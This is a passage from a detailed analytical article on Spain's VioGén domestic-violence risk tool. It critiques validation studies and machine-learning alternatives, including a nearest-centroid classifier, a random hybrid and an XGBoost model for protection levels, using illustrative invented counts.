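If medium and high both count as a warning, the second scale has a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 60%, similar to the American DA-5, a short form of the Danger Assessment. The second scale's AUC is 0.80, compared with 0.54 for the ordinary VPR5.0 score, which did no better than chance at identifying the women who were killed. This difference is the main argument for having a second scale.

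The 0.80 is probably too favourable, though, because the test was not independent. Its 63 killings were among the 159 already used to derive the indicators and their weights, and only the cases of surviving women were new.

The two groups also differed in how their information was collected. All the survivors had gone to the police, but only 27.6% of the women who were killed had done so, about 44 of the 159. For the rest, trained professionals filled in the form after the killing, using the files of the teams that review such cases. They knew how the case had ended and could draw on a more thorough investigation of the killer's life than any officer taking a first report could carry out. Such an investigation can uncover things like money problems, mental disorders and suicide threats.

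Information that only the woman could have given police tends to be missing when she has been killed. Her belief that he was capable of killing her had an odds ratio of 0.13, meaning it was recorded less often in the killings. A likely explanation is that nobody could ask the dead women what they had believed. Physical violence had an odds ratio of 0.34, and López-Ossorio and colleagues suggest that the many unreported cases may explain why earlier violence did not distinguish the killings from other cases. Some indicators included in the scale may also reflect differences between killings investigated afterwards and ordinary police reports, rather than differences in risk. Police use the scale only on women who have come to their attention, but the study gives no separate accuracy for the 44 women who had reported.

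### What a warning means when killings are rare

In the 623 cases, 19% of the women with a medium or high H score had been killed. That figure does not measure the danger to a woman with the same score today, because the researchers assembled a sample in which one woman in ten had been killed.

The current caseload gives a more realistic picture. According to Elia (2026), in *VioGén vigila 107.000 casos y arrastra fallos de protección*, VioGén had 14,037 active cases of special relevance on 31 October 2026. By 23 November, partners or former partners had killed 47 women in Spain that year, 13 of whom had reported violence before. Suppose that all 13 had carried the special-relevance mark:

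13 / 14,037 = 0.00093, or about 1 in 1,080

So even a scale that marked all 13 would have been right in fewer than one in 1,000 of the cases it marked. The true figure must be lower, because more than 14,037 women are marked at some point in a year as cases open and close. Some of the 13 also may not have been active cases, either because police had closed them or because the women lived in Catalonia or the Basque Country.

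The scale would also miss some of the killings. Martínez Garay describes the mark as the result of a high H score. About 13% of active cases have the mark. That is almost exactly the share of the validation sample in the high band, and far below the 44% in the medium and high bands combined. If the mark corresponds to the high band, the relevant sensitivity is 48% (30 of 63 killings), rather than the published 84%. The mark would then have covered about 6 of the 13 women, or one in every 2,300 marked cases.

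Martínez Garay and colleagues made a similar calculation with older figures. They assumed that the scale marked about 11,000 cases, that 16 women a year were killed after filing a report, and that the scale's sensitivity was about 80%. The scale would then identify at most 13 of the 16 women, or one for every 846 marked cases. If every woman killed had filed a report first, the ratio would still be one in 262.

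Better questions would help only to a limited extent. For one in ten flagged women to be a future victim, police would have to select 130 women from 106,992 active cases and include all 13 future victims among them. No published tool comes close to this accuracy.

A scale with such low precision can still be worth using if the cases it marks are much more dangerous than the rest and the response takes little enough police time. If 6 of the 13 women were among the marked cases, a marked woman's risk of being killed would be almost six times that of an unmarked one. An extra hour of police time a month for each marked case would take roughly 100 full-time officers across the country. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many killings it prevents, but it isn't an absurd use of police, particularly as these women have already reported violence and may need help for other reasons.

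How precise a risk scale needs to be depends on what the authorities do with its scores. Judges can see VioGén's results when they decide on pre-trial detention, but Martínez Garay and colleagues point out that detaining the man in every flagged case would mean jailing 846 men to prevent one killing. They accept the same score as grounds for closer police protection, provided there are enough officers, because a mistake then does the man very little harm.

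### Who tests the scores, and for how long

The people who run VioGén have also conducted most of its validation studies. González Álvarez worked at the Interior Ministry when he co-wrote the 2017 and 2021 studies, and López-Ossorio worked first for the National Police and then for the ministry. University researchers took part, journals reviewed the work, and the published figures don't suggest that the team was hiding the tool's weaknesses. But outsiders can't repeat the analyses, because the ministry doesn't release the case data. Martínez Garay, a law professor whose report began as a commission from a human rights organisation, contrasts this with Catalonia, which publishes anonymised data on RisCanvi, its risk tool for prisoners. From the limited figures available, she finds VioGén good at identifying low-risk cases and weaker at identifying high-risk ones.

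The follow-up periods are short. López-Ossorio and colleagues found that, among all cases registered between 2007 and 2015, 9% of women had reported new violence after six months, 11.5% after a year and 14.7% after two years. A six-month study therefore misses more than a third of the women who report again within two years. It also misses unreported violence. In a 2015 national survey, police had learned of only about 27% of the partner violence that women described.

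Police protected the women throughout, and protected those with high scores more closely, so some apparent false alarms may be cases where protection prevented an attack. This affects the H scale study less, because most of the women in it had no police protection.

There appears to be no published validation of the forms introduced with VioGén 2. Valladares Rodríguez (2025), in *Análisis predictivo con machine learning sobre la base de datos VioGén*, proposes adding questions about digital violence, such as forced location tracking and intrusive software, to the follow-up form. In that project's tests, technological factors were the main predictors of serious risk, but the data were synthetic. A model trained on synthetic cases can only recover the patterns built into them, so the result can't show how well these questions would predict violence in real cases.

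The older accuracy figures don't apply to VioGén 2 either. At least the 2016 study, and probably the later ones, measured sensitivity at the boundary between "unappreciated" and "low" risk, and the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad has since abolished the "unappreciated" level. A new validation study would need to report how often violence recurs at each of the four remaining levels. Police scored the first women under the new protocol more than a year ago, so the ministry should already have the data for such a study.

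## A classifier that predicts repeat violence from the first report

VioGén's weights were based on 6,613 cases, a small part of what Spanish police had on file a few years later. In 2021, four researchers trained a classifier on a whole year of first-report forms. One of them worked at the Interior Ministry and had co-written VioGén's validation studies. The researchers concluded that the classifier outperformed VioGén's own scores and that police should switch to it in stages. The figures come from the preprint they released that year.

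Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues used cases from nearly the same months but modelled only the follow-up form, because they wanted to use each case's history. A case has no history in VioGén on the day of the first report, so this classifier could use only the officer's answers.

### From 58 answers to three classes

The team took 44,463 cases from 1 October 2016 to 1 October 2017, each with 58 answers on the VPR. A classifier needs numbers, so they used one-hot encoding, which gives every possible answer its own place in a list and puts a 1 there if the officer chose it and a 0 if not. A question with the answers "yes", "no" and "don't know" takes up three places, and a "yes" becomes 1, 0, 0. This turned the 58 answers into 250 numbers. They gave missing answers their own code, so the classifier could learn whether women with gaps in their forms suffer more attacks.

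To avoid bias, the team removed the demographic data that VioGén stores outside the form. But the 2015 trial form itself asked whether the woman was a foreigner. If the later version kept that question, the classifier could still learn to rate foreign women as safer because they report fewer new attacks.

The team defined the outcome by counting the follow-up forms in which police recorded a new attack. They labelled cases with none "No", cases with one or two "Low", and cases with three or more "High". A higher cut-off worked badly because only about 100 cases had six or more attacks, too few for a model to learn from.

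These classes don't reflect how serious the attacks were. A man who shoves the woman on three occasions belongs in High, while one who attacks her once and puts her in intensive care belongs in Low.

The team also plotted 1,000 randomly chosen cases by their answers on verbal abuse, physical abuse, weapons, escalation and the man's earlier violence against other women. The three classes overlapped. Women with similar answers went on to suffer no attack, one or several, and no method can separate women whose forms are identical.

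### How the nearest-centroid method works

The team tried four standard methods: decision trees, random forests, nearest neighbours (which finds the most similar past cases and predicts their most common outcome) and nearest centroid. Nearest centroid, one of the simplest methods in machine learning, did best. It averages all the past cases in each class to get a centroid, then assigns a new case to the class whose centroid is closest.

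An invented example with two yes-or-no questions shows the procedure. Suppose that in past cases these shares of men had made threats and had become more violent over the previous six months:

| Class | Threats | Escalation | Centroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 20% | 10% | (0.2, 0.1) |
| Low | 40% | 30% | (0.4, 0.3) |
| High | 60% | 70% | (0.6, 0.7) |

A woman whose partner has escalated but made no threats sits at the point (0, 1). Her distance from the High centroid is √((0 − 0.6)² + (1 − 0.7)²), or 0.67. The same calculation for all four possible combinations of answers gives:

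| Threats | Escalation | Distance to No | Distance to Low | Distance to High | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.92 | No |
| Yes | No | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | Low |
| No | Yes | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.67 | High |
| Yes | Yes | 1.20 | 0.92 | 0.50 | High |

The real classifier does the same with 250 numbers instead of two.

With this kind of distance, choosing between two classes is equivalent to comparing a weighted sum with a cut-off. In the example, a woman is closer to High than to No exactly when 0.4 × threats + 0.6 × escalation is more than 0.4. Each weight is the difference between the two classes' shares (0.6 − 0.2 for threats, 0.7 − 0.1 for escalation). The classifier is therefore more like VioGén than the label "machine learning" suggests, and it has the same limits: no answer can change the weight of another, and overlapping answers can count twice. It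 differs from VioGén in that its cut-offs, not just its weights, come from the data, and both are based on far more cases.

Many of the 250 numbers will differ slightly between the classes by chance. The documentation for scikit-learn's *NearestCentroid*, which the team used, describes a remedy called a shrink threshold. The method comes from a 2002 paper on diagnosing cancers from gene expression. For each number, it moves each class's centroid towards the overall average. If the gap is small enough, it closes and that number no longer affects the prediction.

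The method also doesn't adjust for how common each class is. A centroid is an average, so its position doesn't depend on the number of cases in the class. If most women suffer no further attack, a woman halfway between the No and High centroids most likely belongs in No, but the classifier treats the two classes as equally likely. scikit-learn didn't add an option to correct for class size until version 1.6, after the study.

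Nearest centroid ignores class size, which probably helped it on this task. The other methods tend to favour the most common class, which here is No. When the nearest-neighbour method used ten past cases, its F1 for High was 0.00. The best random forest contained a single tree, perhaps because averaging over more trees suppressed predictions of the rare class. A standard correction is to count each rare case several times during training, but the settings that the team searched didn't include it. Nearest centroid may therefore have won because it ignores class size, and a forest with that correction might have done as well or better.

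### Measuring protection and overload

Standard scores treat all errors alike, so the team devised a measure that they call police protection:

police protection = precision for No + F1 for Low + recall for High

The sum is higher if the women a classifier labels No are safe and if it finds most of the women who suffer repeated attacks. A perfect classifier would score 3.

The next table shows an invented group of 1,000 women, with the counts chosen so that they reproduce the classifier's published scores.

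| Predicted class | No further attack | One or two | Three or more | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 440 | 95 | 15 | 550 |
| Low | 100 | 30 | 10 | 140 |
| High | 210 | 75 | 25 | 310 |
| Total | 750 | 200 | 50 | 1,000 |

Precision for No is 440 out of 550, or 0.80. For Low, precision is 30 out of 140 and recall is 30 out of 200, which gives an F1 of 0.18. Recall for High is 25 out of 50, or 0.50. The police protection score is the sum of the No precision, the Low F1 and the High recall, which is 1.48.

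A classifier can easily beat this score without predicting anything useful. One that labels a single safe woman as No and everyone else as High has a precision of 1 for No, an F1 of 0 for Low and a recall of 1 for High, so it scores 2.0. Even a tool that doesn't use the form can do well. If it labels 80% of these 1,000 women as High at random and the rest as No, its precision for No is 0.75, the share of women who suffer no further attack, and its recall for High is 0.80, for a total of 1.55.

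The team saw the problem. They pointed out that police could protect everyone by giving every case the maximum level, at the cost of worse surveillance for the women in most danger. They therefore added a second measure, resources overload, which counts women whose predicted class was too high:

overload = (A + τB + (1 + τ)C) / (2M(1 + τ))

M is the number of women. A is the number labelled Low who suffered no further attack, B is the number labelled High who suffered one or two, and C is the number labelled High who suffered none. Moving a woman from No to Low adds a penalty of 1 unit, and moving her from Low to High adds a further τ. The result ranges from 0 to 0.5.

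With τ at 0.85, the classifier in the table has an overload of (100 + 0.85 × 75 + 1.85 × 210) / 3,700, or about 0.15, compared with about 0.34 for the random tool. A high protection score therefore means little without the corresponding overload.

### The classifier against VioGén

The team trained the models on a random two-thirds of the cases and tested them on the remaining third, about 14,700. To compare the models with VioGén, they recalculated its score for each case from the published weights and converted the five risk levels it used at the time into the three classes. They tried four conversion rules, all of which count "unappreciated" as No, medium as Low and extreme as High. The rules differ on whether low risk counts as No or Low, and whether high risk counts as Low or High.

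| Method | F1 for High | Weighted F1 | Police protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest centroid, shrink threshold 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.55 | 1.45 |
| Nearest centroid, shrink threshold 1 | 0.14 | 0.54 | 1.48 |
| Decision tree | 0.09 | 0.62 | 1.08 |
| Random forest | 0.08 | 0.62 | 1.06 |
| Two nearest neighbours | 0.08 | 0.57 | 1.15 |
| VioGén, lax (low = No, high = Low) | 0.06 | 0.63 | 1.12 |
| VioGén, medium lax (low = Low, high = Low) | 0.06 | 0.47 | 1.20 |
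| VioGén, medium cautious (low = No, high = High) | 0.10 | 0.62 | 1.18 |
| VioGén, cautious (low = Low, high = High) | 0.10 | 0.46 | 1.28 |

The paper lists 0.6 for High under the two lax rules. This must be a typo for 0.06, since the team describes 0.14 as clearly the best result.

The classifier beat every version of VioGén at finding High cases and on police protection. Its weighted F1, which averages the scores for the three classes according to their size, was higher than that of two of the rules and lower than that of the other two.

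All the scores for High are poor. An F1 of 0.14 means that precision or recall is 14% or less. It is almost certainly precision, because the method labels so many women High. If so, at most about one in seven of the women it labelled High went on to suffer three or more recorded attacks.

The headline improvement of 35% overstates the classifier's gain over VioGén. It compares a score of 1.59 for the classifier with 1.18 for VioGén, but the 1.59 is the best setting's score in cross-validation, in which the team split the training cases into ten parts and tested on each part in turn. The 1.18 comes from applying the medium cautious rule to the test cases, where the cautious rule scored 1.28. On the same test cases, the classifier scored 1.45 to 1.48, which is 13% to 16% better than VioGén's best score.

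That may slightly understate the classifier's performance, because the published test results don't include the setting behind the 1.59, a shrink threshold of 5. A threshold of 1 scored 1.535 in cross-validation and 1.48 on the test cases. If the score for a threshold of 5 fell by the same amount, it would be about 1.54, or 20% better than VioGén. However, the team ranked the settings by their F1 for High on the test cases themselves, which tends to overstate the performance of the top-ranked setting.

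A larger doubt concerns how the team converted VioGén's risk levels into the three classes. They presented their four rules as covering all the possibilities, but six rules keep the levels in order and use all three classes. One of the two they left out counts low risk as Low and everything from medium upwards as High. Compared with the cautious rule, it would leave precision for No unchanged and could only raise recall for High. Its F1 for Low might fall, so the total could rise or fall. Still, this untested rule gives the version of VioGén most likely to match the classifier.

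The classifier was also trained to predict three or more attacks, whereas VioGén's developers chose its weights to predict any new report within six months. They set its thresholds so that the share of cases at each level matched experts' ratings in a pilot study, and they did not intend "high" to mean three or more attacks.

Invented counts that reproduce VioGén's published scores under the cautious rule help to show where the difference comes from.

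| Out of 1,000 women | VioGén, cautious rule | Nearest centroid |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled No | 345 | 550 |
| Labelled Low | 565 | 140 |
| of whom no further attack | 410 | 100 |
| Labelled High | 90 | 310 |
| of whom no further attack | 55 | 210 |
| of whom one or two | 28 | 75 |
| of whom three or more | 7 | 25 |

These counts are only an illustration, since others would also fit the scores. In this example, the classifier finds more of the women in most danger mainly because it labels over three times as many women High as the other tool does. Precision for High is about 8% for both tools. The drawback is that the classifier also moves women from the middle risk class to No.

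### Moving between the two tools by coin toss

The team designed a hybrid of the two tools rather than proposing to replace VioGén overnight. The hybrid starts with VioGén's prediction and moves it towards the classifier's at random. If the two predictions agree, nothing changes. If they are one class apart, the hybrid makes one random draw, and if they are two classes apart, it makes two. Each draw has a probability μ, between 0 and 1, of moving the prediction one class. The hybrid therefore matches VioGén when μ = 0 and the classifier when μ = 1.

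To choose μ, police would first measure τ in the field and decide how much overload they could accept. In the paper's example, τ is 0.85, VioGén's overload is 0.14, and police accept a 4% rise in overload, to 0.1456. On the overload curve, that limit corresponds to a maximum μ of 0.651, which raises police protection by 13%, from 1.31 to 1.485.

The team describes this as a 4% investment that buys 13% more protection. The 4% is a rise in the overload score, which covers only women whose predicted class was too high, so it isn't 4% of police budgets or hours. The 13% is a rise in a sum of three unlike quantities, so it doesn't mean that police would protect 13% more women or prevent 13% of attacks.

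The result also depends heavily on τ. The team calculates that the classifier wastes less than VioGén when τ is below about 0.5, and more when it is above. A τ of 0.85 assumes that going from Low to High takes fewer police resources than going from No to Low. Under the cautious rule, Low covers VioGén's low and medium levels, where police make phone calls and patrol occasionally, and High begins at the level where they watch the man frequently. The second step surely takes more resources. If it takes ten times as much as the first, the classifier's overload is 0.14 and VioGén's is 0.06, using the invented counts above. The extra protection would then take far more police resources than the example suggests.

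Another objection is that the coin tosses could give two women with exactly the same answers different risk levels. An officer could not explain the difference to either woman, because it would be random. If VioGén labels a woman No and the classifier labels her High, then with μ at 0.651 she has about a 12% chance of staying at No, a 45% chance of ending up at Low and a 42% chance of High. The tosses can also lower a level. A woman whom VioGén rates High might drop to No, although the current protocol forbids even an experienced officer to go below the recommended level.

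### The case for gradual adoption

Police protect the women whose cases supply the data, so past records can't fully show which tool is better, and a control group without protection would be unethical. The team therefore wanted to learn by using the hybrid. Police would begin with a small μ, such as 0.1, and track the figures on repeat violence. If the figures improved after a prudent time, police would raise μ a little. If they got worse, police would return to the last value that had worked. The team expected to notice any decline quickly this way.

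The effect probably wouldn't be visible in the overall rate of new violence. If the two tools disagree about half of all women and μ is 0.1, the coin flips would change roughly one prediction in twenty. Even if new violence among the women whose predictions changed fell from 25% to 20%, the overall rate would drop by a quarter of a percentage point. With about 44,000 new cases a year, chance alone can move the rate by that much from one year to the next, and changes in the law or in women's willingness to report could also move it.

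The coin flips would allow a better test, which the team doesn't propose. Among women on whom the two tools disagree, chance decides who gets the new level, as in a clinical trial. Police could compare the roughly 2,200 women a year whose level the coins changed with the roughly 20,000 whose level stayed the same, treating raised and lowered levels separately. Groups of that size are large enough to detect a fall in repeat violence from 25% to 20%. Police contact affects whether women report violence, so the comparison would also need interviews with them. If the coins could only raise a level, no woman would get less protection than VioGén recommends, though police would need more staff.

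The team also argued that a crime policy succeeds if crime falls, whatever the cause. A government may accept that standard, but a police force deciding whether to raise μ needs to know whether μ caused the fall.

Spain's public documents give no sign that police have adopted the hybrid. *Comprehensive follow-up system in cases of Gender Violence*, the Spanish Ministry of the Interior's current web page on VioGén, still calls the system an "actuarial risk assessment model", meaning one that scores validated indicators with statistics. The protocol now in preparation is to include indicators such as digital harassment and economic control, according to RTVE's *Maslaska defiende que la violencia machista es una "realidad"* (2026). If the old form's answers overlap as much as the team's plots suggest, adding questions may improve the predictions more than changing how the existing answers are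 combined.

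## A model that chooses the protection level directly

Over two years, Spanish police filled in an average of 5.66 follow-up forms per woman. Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues used these forms to train a model that chooses a protection level directly, without first calculating a risk score. They concluded that it would have corrected more than 25% of the cases in which VioGén assigned too little protection.

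Their cleaned data covered 44,655 cases and 252,689 follow-up forms (VPERs). Police recorded new violence at least once in 9,086 of the cases, about one in five. New violence includes threats and breaches of court orders, as it does in VioGén. Breaches were the most common type and usually occurred together with threats.

### How the team worked out the optimal level

The team wanted to avoid thresholds based on the designers' judgement, so they used actual outcomes to give every past form an "optimal level". They describe this as the lowest level that results in no new violence before the next scheduled review.

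The team treated the level the officer applied as optimal if the next form recorded no new violence. If that form did record new violence, they counted the days between the two forms and chose the lowest level with a review deadline shorter than that. If no deadline was short enough, they chose the extreme level.

In the paper's example, police apply a low level and new violence follows ten days after the form. The 30-day deadline for medium risk would have come too late, but the 7-day deadline for high risk would have come in time. The optimal level is therefore high. With the deadlines in force at the time, the rule works out as follows:

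| Days until a form records new violence | Optimal level |
|---|---|
| More than 60 | Low |
| 31 to 60 | Medium |
| 8 to 30 | High |
| 7 or fewer | Extreme |

This calculation does not show that high-level protection would have stopped the attack. The high level counts as sufficient only because its deadline falls before the attack. The man might still have attacked on day ten, three days after the review.

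The severity of an incident does not affect the optimal level either. If police record an insult after five days, the optimal level is extreme, while if they record a stabbing after three months, it can be low. The days are also counted to the next form rather than to the attack itself. If a man attacks a woman on day 3 and she tells police at her routine review on day 30, her optimal level is high, though it would have been extreme if she had called them at once.

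The team says that the review deadlines are arbitrary and based on experts' experience, and it planned to derive better ones from data. Until someone does, the method only moves the subjective decision from the score's thresholds to the deadlines.

### Ordinal classification and XGBoost

Protection levels have an order, but an ordinary classifier ignores it and treats confusing low with extreme as no worse than confusing low with medium. The team therefore used a version of ordinal classification proposed by Eibe Frank and Mark Hall, which replaces one choice among five levels with four yes-or-no questions: whether the woman needs more than "unappreciated" protection (the lowest level at the time), more than low, more than medium, and more than high.

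For each question, a separate model estimates the chance of a "yes". Subtracting each chance from the one before it gives the chance of each level. Suppose the four chances for one woman are 80%, 45%, 15% and 5%.

| Level | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Unappreciated | 100 − 80 | 20% |
| Low | 80 − 45 | 35% |
| Medium | 45 − 15 | 30% |
| High | 15 − 5 | 10% |
| Extreme | 5 | 5% |

The method picks the most likely level, here low, even though it estimates a 45% chance that this woman needs more protection. That is a strange choice for a team that considers overprotection a better mistake than underprotection. A more cautious rule could choose the lowest level that leaves, say, at most a 20% chance of needing more, which for her would be medium.

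The team also tried to make the model cautious by giving the "yes" forms two, four or eight times the weight of the others when training each yes-or-no model. Underestimation, the share of forms for which the model chose less than the optimal level, stayed at about 11.5% whatever the weight. This is puzzling, because heavier weights should raise the estimated chances, and the paper offers no explanation.

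The team estimated the four chances with XGBoost, a program that builds decision trees one after another. The first tree makes a rough estimate, and the program fits each later tree to the remaining errors. For example, the first tree might give all women whose partners have approached them the same chance of needing more than low protection. If that estimate is too small for women whose partners have also broken a court order, a later tree can add a correction for them alone. The final estimate is the sum of the first estimate and many corrections, whereas a random forest averages separately grown trees.

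### What case history added

The model could use three kinds of information. The first was the answers on the current form, which the team turned into 85 numbers. The second was background that VioGén's score doesn't use, such as the ages of the man and the woman, the police force that took the complaint and the population of the municipality. The third was the history of the case. The team trained versions with and without the background and case history, and compared them with VioGén's recommendations for the same forms.

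| | Accuracy | Underestimation |
|---|---|---|
| VioGén's recommended level | 80.57% | 15.54% |
| Model: form answers only | 78.79% | 15.45% |
| Model: form and background | 79.38% | 14.50% |
| Model: form and history | 81.07% | 11.72% |
| Model: form, background and history | 81.24% | 11.52% |

The headline figure compares the first and last rows. Underestimation fell from 15.54% to 11.52% of forms, a drop of four percentage points, or 26%. Accuracy rose by less than one percentage point.

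With only the form answers, the model was less accurate than VioGén and underestimated about as often. Adding background information reduced underestimation slightly, but accuracy stayed below VioGén's. Only the versions with case history beat VioGén on both measures. Using the order of the levels mattered much less than adding case history. An ordinary XGBoost classifier, which ignores that order, reached 81.01% accuracy and 11.71% underestimation with all the information.

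The comparison probably favours VioGén somewhat, because officers see its recommendation before they choose a level, and the level they choose usually becomes the optimal one. Still, VioGén calculates its recommendation from the follow-up form, so a flexible model given the same answers should be able to nearly copy it. A much more complex method, with more than 250,000 forms, did not improve on the weighted sum.

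The study therefore supports using case history more strongly than it supports replacing VioGén's scoring rule. The researchers never tested the obvious alternative, a weighted sum with a few extra points for history. They did try logistic regression, which is close to a weighted sum, but published only the XGBoost results, so the paper doesn't show how much of the improvement depends on XGBoost. If a few points for history would produce most of the improvement, police could add them and keep a score that an officer can check by hand.

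"History" also covers two kinds of information. About 170 of its 179 numbers record whether each coded answer has gone up or down since the previous form, for example because the man has become jealous or has stopped making threats. The other nine summarise the case so far, and seven of them describe the levels that officers had applied before: the first, the latest and how often the woman had been at each of the five. The team didn't test the two kinds separately, and the difference matters because of how the team defined the optimal level.

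### Predicting the violence or predicting the officer

The optimal level can never be lower than the level the officer applied. If an officer rates a woman's risk as high and nothing happens, high counts as the optimal level, even if a phone call would have been enough. The data therefore can't be used to detect when officers over-protect. Some invented cases show the effect on VioGén's results.

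| VioGén recommends | Officer applies | Next form | Optimal level | VioGén's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | No new violence | Low | Correct |
| Low | Low | Threat after 10 days | High | Too low |
| Low | Medium | No new violence | Medium | Too low |
| Medium | Low | No new violence | Low | Too high |
| Extreme | Extreme | Attack the next day | Extreme | Correct |

The case in the third row is very common. Officers raised VioGén's level on 22,387 forms, and each counts as an underestimate by VioGén whether or not new violence followed. These forms make up 57% of its 39,269 underestimates. New violence followed at most about 2,350 of them, a limit calculated from the published tables. So police recorded no new violence for at least 20,000 forms, more than half of VioGén's underestimates.

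Some of those officers were surely right to raise the level. They had usually spoken to the woman, and the extra patrols may be why nothing happened. But others may have raised the level needlessly, and we can't tell from the data which officers did.

The same definition explains why the officers' own levels appear 92.45% accurate, far better than either tool. The remaining 7.55% are the forms that were followed by new violence, except those already at the extreme level. The figure would be just as high if officers had given most women far more protection than they needed, provided the men stayed away.

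A model trained on this target mostly learns to predict what officers will decide, and the level they chose last time strongly predicts the level they will choose now. Totals by level from the published tables support this reading.

| Level | VioGén recommended | Officers applied | Model chose | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unappreciated | 117,379 | 108,527 | 101,479 | 98,120 |
| Low | 88,000 | 94,033 | 99,260 | 96,957 |
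| Medium | 39,314 | 41,208 | 42,793 | 40,969 |
| High | 5,971 | 7,519 | 7,747 | 11,905 |
| Extreme | 2,025 | 1,402 | 1,410 | 4,738 |

At the two highest levels, the model would have assigned protection to almost the same number of women as the officers did, far fewer than the optimal number. These may not be the same women, but the similar totals are what one would expect from a model that is better at anticipating officers' decisions than at anticipating violence.

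The paper doesn't compare the model with a rule that repeats each woman's previous level. If such a rule came close to 81% accuracy, most of the model's success would be due to officers' consistency.

One of its findings on history does rest on recorded violence alone. When a form reported new violence, more followed in the next period 15.3% of the time, about twice the 7.1% rate after other forms. However, the follow-up form already asks about violence since the last assessment, so this finding doesn't show that older history would add anything.

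### Gains at the bottom of the scale

The improvement was very uneven across levels. The next table shows how many forms each tool placed at too low a level. The model's figures come from the best of ten runs, so they are slightly better than the averages above.

| Optimal level | Forms | VioGén too low | Model too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 96,957 | 18,763 | 10,821 |
| Medium | 40,969 | 9,867 | 7,644 |
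| High | 11,905 | 7,239 | 6,667 |
| Extreme | 4,738 | 3,400 | 3,915 |
| Total above "unappreciated" | 154,569 | 39,269 | 29,047 |

Of the 10,222 underestimates that the model avoided, 7,942 (78%) were between the two lowest levels, "unappreciated" and low. A woman without a protection order gained little beyond a scheduled review when she moved from the first to the second. At least 11,143 of VioGén's 18,763 errors between these two levels were forms on which an officer had raised the level to low and nothing followed.

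The model also assigned too high a level on 18,298 forms, compared with VioGén's 9,833. The team considers this a slight mistake, because overestimating doesn't lead to new violence. That is fair when a woman gets one extra phone call, and most of the overestimates were by a single level. But police time spent on her isn't available for someone else.

Merging the two lowest levels in the published tables gives a rough idea of what the result would mean on today's four-level scale.

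| Two lowest levels merged | Accuracy | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| VioGén | 89.5% | 20,506 | 6,065 |
| Model | 89.4% | 18,226 | 8,589 |

The reduction in underestimates falls from 26% to 11%, and the model loses its small lead in accuracy. Most of the published advantage therefore comes from a distinction that police no longer make. A model trained on four levels from the start might do better, and the review deadlines have also changed.

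### The extreme cases

The model did worse than VioGén on the forms where mistakes matter most, those with an optimal level of extreme. VioGén placed 1,338 of these 4,738 forms correctly, and the model placed 823. Most of the model's errors on these forms were off by more than one level. It placed 2,781 of them at medium or below, compared with VioGén's 2,784. With either tool, the women in almost three in five of these cases would have received occasional patrols at most. The team says the model rated the misclassified cases high, only one level down, but this is true only of the errors it made beyond VioGén's total.

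VioGén's lead is also less impressive than it looks, because in 1,249 of its 1,338 correct answers the officer had accepted its recommendation of extreme, which makes extreme the optimal level by definition. On 3,336 of the 4,738 forms, officers had applied a lower level and a form recording new violence followed within a week. VioGén had recommended extreme on only 89 of those 3,336 forms. The paper doesn't report how many of them the model assigned to extreme.

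A low hit rate on these forms doesn't necessarily mean that mortal danger went unnoticed. A woman also falls into this group if a man breaks a court order by sending a message two days after a review, which would not normally justify guarding her round the clock. Because the optimal level mixes urgent danger with minor incidents that came to light quickly, a model that predicted it perfectly would assign guards to many women who don't need them.

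### Could the model have prevented 10,222 attacks?

The team describes the difference between the two tools as "10,222 cases of recidivism that could have been prevented". The study can't support this, because the figure is a count of forms, and one woman may have several. It is also a net difference in underestimates, and over half of VioGén's underestimates were not followed by new violence.

For a better recommendation to have prevented the new violence that did occur, the officer would have had to accept it, the local unit would have had to carry out the extra measures, and those measures would have had to stop the man. The team had data on what happened to women at the level an officer applied, but not on what would have happened to the same women at a higher level. The team could call the attacks preventable only by assuming that the next level up works, which is hard to establish.

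A more defensible claim is that the model's level was at least as high as the optimal level on 10,222 more forms. But the same could be said of a tool that simply put everyone one level higher, so the case for the model depends on the accuracy figures, which barely changed.

The test may also have overstated the model's performance. The team split the forms at random for cross-validation, and they don't mention keeping each woman's forms together. If they didn't, the model could train on a woman's June form and then be tested on her May form. The June form contains the level that the officer applied in May, which is usually the right answer for the May form. Two ages, a police force and the exact population of a small town come close to identifying a woman, so XGBoost might have been able to match her forms. Outsiders can't tell how much this helped. Training on cases opened in 2016 and testing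 on those opened in late 2017 would have avoided the problem and been closer to how police would use the model.

### VioGén since the study

Neither the team nor the ministry appears to have published a follow-up that tests the model on newer cases. Eticas (2024), an outside organisation that audits algorithms, also proposed applying machine learning to VioGén's records. It approached the ministry in 2018 and later suggested drawing lessons from the records with supervised learning, which fits a model to past cases with known outcomes. It says officials received the suggestion well but took no action. The ministry shared its data for the 2021 study, whose team included one of its own staff, but this doesn't show that it wanted to use the result.

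When the government presented VioGén 2, the Ministerio de Política Territorial y Memoria Democrática (2025) described it as combining "the most advanced technology" with the experience of specialised officers. VioGén 2 still has no learned model, though police must consider a case's history before closing it.

The ministry has since commissioned Miguel Hernández University in Elche to review VioGén 2's instruments, according to a notice carried in April by Ground News' *The New Viogen-2 System Will Improve Risk Assessment in Gender-Based Violence* (2026). The team comes from the university's crime research centre and its institute for operations research, which uses mathematics to plan how organisations use limited resources. The notice doesn't mention machine learning.

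These researchers couldn't use the 2021 model as it is, because police now use the follow-up form differently. But they could easily test its most useful finding by adding a few facts about each woman's history to the existing score and checking whether the new score predicts recorded violence better. If they left out earlier protection levels and used violence as the outcome, the result wouldn't depend on officers' earlier decisions.

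## Learned models tested on police and court records in other countries

The Spanish model that chose protection levels beat VioGén only when it had each woman's case history, and much of its success probably came from predicting officers' decisions. Researchers in Britain and the United States trained their models to predict recorded violence instead, such as a new report, charge or arrest within a fixed period. Their studies are therefore a better test of whether the gain comes from the algorithm or the records.

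### DASH and the officer's grade

Most British police forces assess risk with a questionnaire called DASH (Domestic Abuse, Stalking and Honour Based Violence), introduced in 2009. An officer who answers a call asks the victim 27 questions, such as whether she feels isolated and whether the abuser has ever tried to strangle her. The officer grades the case as standard, medium or high risk, where high means serious harm could happen at any time. Guidance suggests a high grade for 14 or more "yes" answers, but the officer decides, so DASH is a form of structured professional judgement. Police refer high-risk victims to a panel of local agencies that plans their protection.

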